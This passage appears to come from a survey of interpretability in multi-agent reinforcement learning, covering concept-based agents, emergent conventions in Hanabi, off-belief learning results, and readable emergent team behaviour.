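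*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) builds a similar idea into a recurrent network, replacing its usual memory with an estimate and a measure of uncertainty. Researchers would still need to compare these numbers with the true state, because calling them beliefs doesn't guarantee that they are accurate.

### Agents that act through named concepts

Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, took this further by making everything an agent uses to choose its actions readable. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes the method in detail. One part of the network turns the observation into estimates of named concepts, such as a teammate's position or whether the teammate is holding soup. The other part chooses an action from those estimates alone. Training minimises

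L = L_reward + λ · L_concepts

L_reward is the usual reinforcement learning loss, L_concepts measures the errors in the concept estimates, and λ sets the weight given to those errors. The simulator supplies the true concept values during training. After training, researchers can replace one estimate with a fixed value and measure how much reward the team loses.

In a cooking game, this revealed a difference between pairs of agents that reward alone would not explain. The kitchen had ingredients and tools on both sides, so two agents could either work together or ignore each other. When the researchers blocked all the concepts about the teammate, one pair's reward collapsed, while another pair's stayed the same because its members were working independently. The same test found agents that contributed nothing, since blocking their information about themselves made no difference to the team.

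The researchers then blocked the teammate concepts one at a time and found that the cooperating agents relied almost entirely on which way the teammate was facing. They repeated the test using only directions that occur in normal play, so unfamiliar inputs probably don't explain the result. When they trained new agents without the facing-direction concept, those agents relied on whether the teammate had soup instead. Knowing which concept an agent relies on makes it easier to predict when cooperation will fail, such as with a partner who faces a different way while doing the same job.

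This method requires people to choose the concepts in advance. Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply a related design to the way a team divides credit among its members. *Escaping Local Views* has agents with limited sight learn concepts without labels, then names each concept after the part of the observation it most helps to reconstruct. In a StarCraft battle, these names included individual enemies, teammates and past actions. Performance fell when the researchers forced a concept to be always present or always absent, so the agents were using the concepts. The names are less certain than in Grupen and colleagues' method because people assign them after training.

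### Private codes in Hanabi

Agents can also become hard to read when they develop a code with their partners. The standard test is Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards. The deck has five colours, each numbered from 1 to 5, and the team tries to play each colour in order, for a maximum score of 25. Players use a limited supply of hints to tell a partner which of their cards have a certain colour or number. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) separates play with familiar partners from play with strangers.

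The rules require hints to be true, so a card that a partner calls green is green. If the partners have agreed to point out a colour only when the card is safe to play, "green" also means "play this card". Agents trained by self-play develop many such conventions, and different training runs produce different ones, so a hint that one team understands may mean something completely different to another.

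Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, use a small game to show how self-play agents can develop codes that other partners misread. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Self-play agents use the light as a code and earn 10 with their own partners. But agents in some runs use "on" for cat and agents in others use it for dog, so partners from different runs earn 10 about half the time and lose 10 the rest. With off-belief learning, Alice shows Bob the pet, which earns 10 − 5 = 5 with any partner trained the same way.

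The method prevents private codes by having agents take past actions at face value. Each agent interprets past actions as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them, and assumes that everyone will follow the new policy π₁ from now on. If h is what a player has seen and done, the value of the player's position is

V(h) = the average of V^π₁(τ) over complete histories τ drawn from B_π₀(τ | h)

Here B_π₀ is the belief the player would have if everyone had followed π₀ so far, and V^π₁ is the expected score if everyone follows π₁ afterwards. At the first level, π₀ chooses actions at random. In Kuhn poker, a random player is as likely to bet with a jack as with a king, so a bet would reveal nothing about the card. But a Hanabi hint would still reveal a colour or number, because the rules guarantee it.

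Assuming that future play will be competent is just as important. If Alice expected Bob to guess at random even after seeing the pet, she would take the reward of 1 and end the game. In theory, if players take turns, a given π₀ always leads to the same π₁, so separate training runs should produce the same policy.

In Hanabi, a belief network first learns to predict the player's own cards from games of random play. During training, the program draws possible hands from this network and simulates what would happen next with each. Ataraxos also uses a belief network. In its Hanabi version, the belief network has about 7 million parameters and the policy network has 5.9 million, according to Sokota and colleagues.

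Researchers can then repeat the method with the finished policy as the new π₀. Second-level agents assume that their partners' past actions were sensible first-level actions, and each further level adds another step of inference. The table gives average scores for two players. *Cross-play* pairs agents from separate training runs of the same method. The last column gives the agents' scores when paired with an agent trained to imitate people.

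| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD, an earlier self-play method | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

SAD used a different network, so its scores aren't directly comparable, but a drop from 23.97 to 2.52 is far too large for the network difference to explain. Other-Play prevents codes that depend on arbitrary labels, such as treating red differently from blue, but researchers have to specify which labels are interchangeable.

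Without conventions, the first-level agents scored about three points lower in self-play, but their actions were much easier to follow. They knew both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards they played. For another 28% they knew only the number, and in the cases Hu and colleagues inspected, the card was safe to play whatever its colour. By the fourth level, the agents had regained almost all of those points, but they played fewer cards they had fully identified and relied more on what their partners' actions implied. A person can still trace these inferences from one level to the next, which isn't possible with the codes that self-play agents develop by accident.

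Agreement between training runs also doesn't guarantee that agents will play well with every unfamiliar partner. Fourth-level agents scored 21.78 with a partner that hinted mainly by colour, but only 14.46 with one that relied on numbers.

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) provide a stronger test with human-like partners. They trained these partners on more than 100,000 two-player games between people, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for moving away from human habits. Fourth-level off-belief agents averaged 21.04 with these partners, although they had not learned from human games. Other-Play agents averaged 13.91 and ordinary self-play agents 10.16. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, averaged 5.43, or 9.91 when given a description of the conventions people use. Newer language models may do much better. Dizdarević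 and colleagues note that they still need to test the human-like partners against real people.

### Understanding the policy and understanding the outcome

Even if people can read every agent's policy, they may not understand what the agents do together. The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market used readable tables, but the researchers had to force price cuts to discover that the sellers punished each other. The AI Economist's tax schedules were also easy to read but hard to explain.

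In a capture-the-flag game described in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, the red team's reward rose sharply during training. When researchers blocked the agents' concepts one at a time at that point, the results suggested that the reward rose because the two red agents had taken on different roles. One relied on information about its home flag and the opposing attacker, as a defender would, while the other relied on information about both flags and all the other players, as an attacker would. The researchers saw the same two roles when they watched the agents play.

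Limited sight can make a team's behaviour easier to describe. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* also reports an experiment in which three agents chased a fourth. When the pursuers could see only themselves and their target, each learned to approach from the same angle every time. Pursuers that could also see their teammates adjusted their angles as they went, which made them harder to predict. They could still catch the target when moving at half its speed, while the pursuers with limited sight were already failing at 80% of its speed.
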